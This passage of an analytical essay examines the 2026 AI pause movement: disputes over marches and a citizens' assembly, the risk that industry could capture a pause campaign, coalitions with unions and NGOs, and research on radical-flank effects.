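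A separate account, *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), supports the denial. At its author's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three about other things. The summary mentioned extinction first and then many other concerns. Another table could agree only that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. Neither writer heard every conversation in the room, so a few people may have come to support a pause. Still, two independent descriptions of a long list of concerns are better evidence than the organizers' claim, which they made while asking for donations.

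The assembly consisted of people who had just been on a march about AI, not a representative sample of the public. Citizens' assemblies normally draw members by lot so that they resemble the population. Even unanimous support for a pause would therefore have been weak evidence of what everyone else thought.

Accounts of the march's message differ. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer wrote that the placards "weren't anti-technology". *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* reports that about half of the placards carried PauseAI's messages and a third Pull the Plug's, but that at least one homemade placard cursed AI and the crowd chanted "Stop the slop!" Its writer, who expects AI to be good for humanity if it doesn't cause extinction, heard mostly general hostility to big technology companies and would probably not attend another joint march. A full-time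 PauseAI volunteer replied that the crowd had grown and that the message had suffered little. Both could be right, but growing attendance may hide the loss of a campaign's most committed supporters if less committed ones replace them.

### Could someone else take control of the movement?

A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay passed on an argument from a private group chat that a campaign for an AI ban can end up serving someone else's purpose, even if it keeps its slogan. According to this argument, the campaign wins the support of many people who want the government to do something about AI. The campaigners are not especially skilled politicians, so more skilled ones will take over that support and direct it where they like. Many supporters will follow because they never paid close attention to the details.

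In the group chat's example, AI companies could set up a consortium that claims to regulate the industry. They could win seats on the panel that approves AI research, forbid their competitors' work and continue their own. If governments signed a treaty, the companies could obtain an exemption for "safety research" and use it to keep building more powerful systems. The public would believe it had won a pause, while the danger remained and the leading companies had fewer rivals.

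The argument's historical precedent is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railroads and which the railroads arguably came to use against competition. Another commenter objected that this example shows the capture of a regulator, so it would count equally against regulation that experts had negotiated quietly, without a public movement. The commenter who had relayed the argument replied that the danger might still be greater for a movement, because private negotiators can keep closer control of their demands.

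The worry about exemptions is realistic, since Anthropic's own 14-day wait already has one for safety research. The prediction that skilled politicians will take over the cause is less certain. They have adopted it, but so far they have kept its substance. According to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar presented their bill as a way to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The word "oligarchs" gives the cause a left-wing tone that PauseAI avoids, but the bill would still ban superintelligence.

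Da Rui and Fournes accept that others could take over a badly organized movement. To prevent this, they rely mainly on making a precise demand, since supporters who have asked for a binding treaty can see that a voluntary consortium is not one. They also want to stay nonpartisan, divide power between the center and the branches, and teach volunteers to expect tricks from the industry. A director of PauseAI Australia described a case in which a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines that would rate companies by their contribution to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative with experience of climate campaigns warned that companies could exploit such ratings, as they had exploited green labels.

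These protections have gaps. The organization had not finished bringing its branches' websites and social media accounts under central control when da Rui and Fournes wrote. The license also doesn't bind PauseAI US, which is independent. One commenter noted that outsiders will credit or blame each group for what the other does as long as the two share a name. Funders can also influence a campaign. Pull the Plug has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry, according to Formosa Deportiva. The backer may be sincere, but members who don't know who the backer is can't judge that for themselves.

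The best reply to this argument is that having no pause movement may be worse. Public anger about AI is growing whether or not PauseAI organizes it. The commenter from CeSIA thought that a public movement on AI was unavoidable, and that if PauseAI did not lead it, a group concerned with jobs, copyright or some other risk would. Without a group that keeps asking for a pause, the same skilled politicians would find a public that was angry but had no clear demand. This is a reason for PauseAI to exist, but not a reason for it to recruit as widely as possible, because a small group can also keep asking for a pause.

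### What allies gave each other in 2026

For the February march, the groups jointly asked the British government for a global pause on frontier research and for binding citizens' assemblies, as MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reported. Pull the Plug was thus supporting a pause that would leave existing chatbots and data centers alone, and PauseAI UK was supporting assemblies that might decide against a pause. If an assembly did, the groups would have to choose between accepting a democratic decision and pressing for their own policy. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) led with its own aim of getting the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause.

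Pull the Plug's partners in December included Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK and Extinction Rebellion. Campaigners against data centers came from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* objected to "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI" and called for regulation. The group's name suggests that it wants to abolish AI, but better control of AI could satisfy that complaint. Marchers' placards included "Stop AI before it stops us" and "It's not too late to regulate", so newspaper readers would get a different impression of the march depending on which one they saw in a photograph.

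The broadest American alliance formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). PauseAI and ControlAI signed it alongside the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (part of the largest American union federation), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles under five themes, including corporate accountability and avoiding the concentration of power. It also quoted a supporter who said the declaration "makes clear AI has incredible opportunities". The declaration lacked the simplicity of a single demand, but signing it placed the pause groups beside unions and churches that are hard to dismiss as technophobes or as a fringe.

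Some allies accepted a narrower demand. In October, online creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers asked their audiences to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", in a campaign supported by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. A slowdown is a weaker demand than a pause, but it is still about pace and not about AI art. The same nonprofit ran a songwriting contest, and the winning song mourned what people lose when machines make art. An organization that worries about catastrophe was thus paying for a complaint that making AI safe would not resolve. That may attract musicians without changing the nonprofit's policy, though listeners won't learn the policy from the song.

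WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asked the European Union both to strengthen data protection and to lead efforts toward a temporary pause on dangerous systems. Someone who cares only about data protection could sign it, so a large number of signatures would be poor evidence of support for the pause.

Labor is a difficult ally because unions disagree about AI and data centers. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that the building trades unions are among the strongest supporters of data centers, which give their members work, while other unions fear that AI will take their members' jobs. Union opposition helped defeat bills to regulate data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. A pause campaign that also called for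 a halt to data centers would therefore gain support from local protesters but lose it among building trades workers. Even without that demand, the campaign might lose some of these workers, since companies that can't train larger models may build fewer data centers.

Partners can also disagree about facts. Some opponents of AI companies think talk of extinction is industry hype. Some safety campaigners think local protesters greatly exaggerate how much water data centers use, and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* makes the same judgment. Such allies can protest together if each keeps quiet about the other's main argument, but to write a law they must decide whether it should limit water use, frontier training or both.

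### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought successful movements need four roles: citizens who accept the cause, organizers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue into public view. They cast PauseAI as the organizer, and groups that build on general anti-AI feeling as the rebels. They consider the rebels useful but say PauseAI must not look like one. They acknowledge that Moyer's scheme is a rule of thumb drawn from experience.

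Experiments offer some support for the idea that radical groups can help moderate ones. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg described fictional moderate and radical groups to 2,772 people in studies of animal rights and climate campaigns. Participants supported the moderate group more when the radical group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Extreme aims without extreme tactics did not have this effect.

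Real protests can work the same way. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil, a disruptive protest group, blocked a London motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. But radical tactics can hurt a wider cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow estimated that violent protests in the 1960s pushed some white Americans toward Richard Nixon, who promised law and order.

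The helpful effect depends on people telling the two groups apart. That was easy in the experiments, where participants read a description of each, and fairly easy in Britain, where Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades. Few people know PauseAI, and many could mistake it for Stop AI. A reader who learns of a blockade by "AI protesters" has no moderate group in mind to compare them with.

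If the results do apply to AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would not by itself make PauseAI look moderate, because only tactics made a difference in the experiments. Stop AI's sit-ins and Pull the Plug's interruptions of industry events might, although both are mild compared with destroying property. PauseAI would benefit most by keeping a visible distance from groups that use such tactics. Marching with Pull the Plug in February brought PauseAI a larger crowd but made that distance harder to see.
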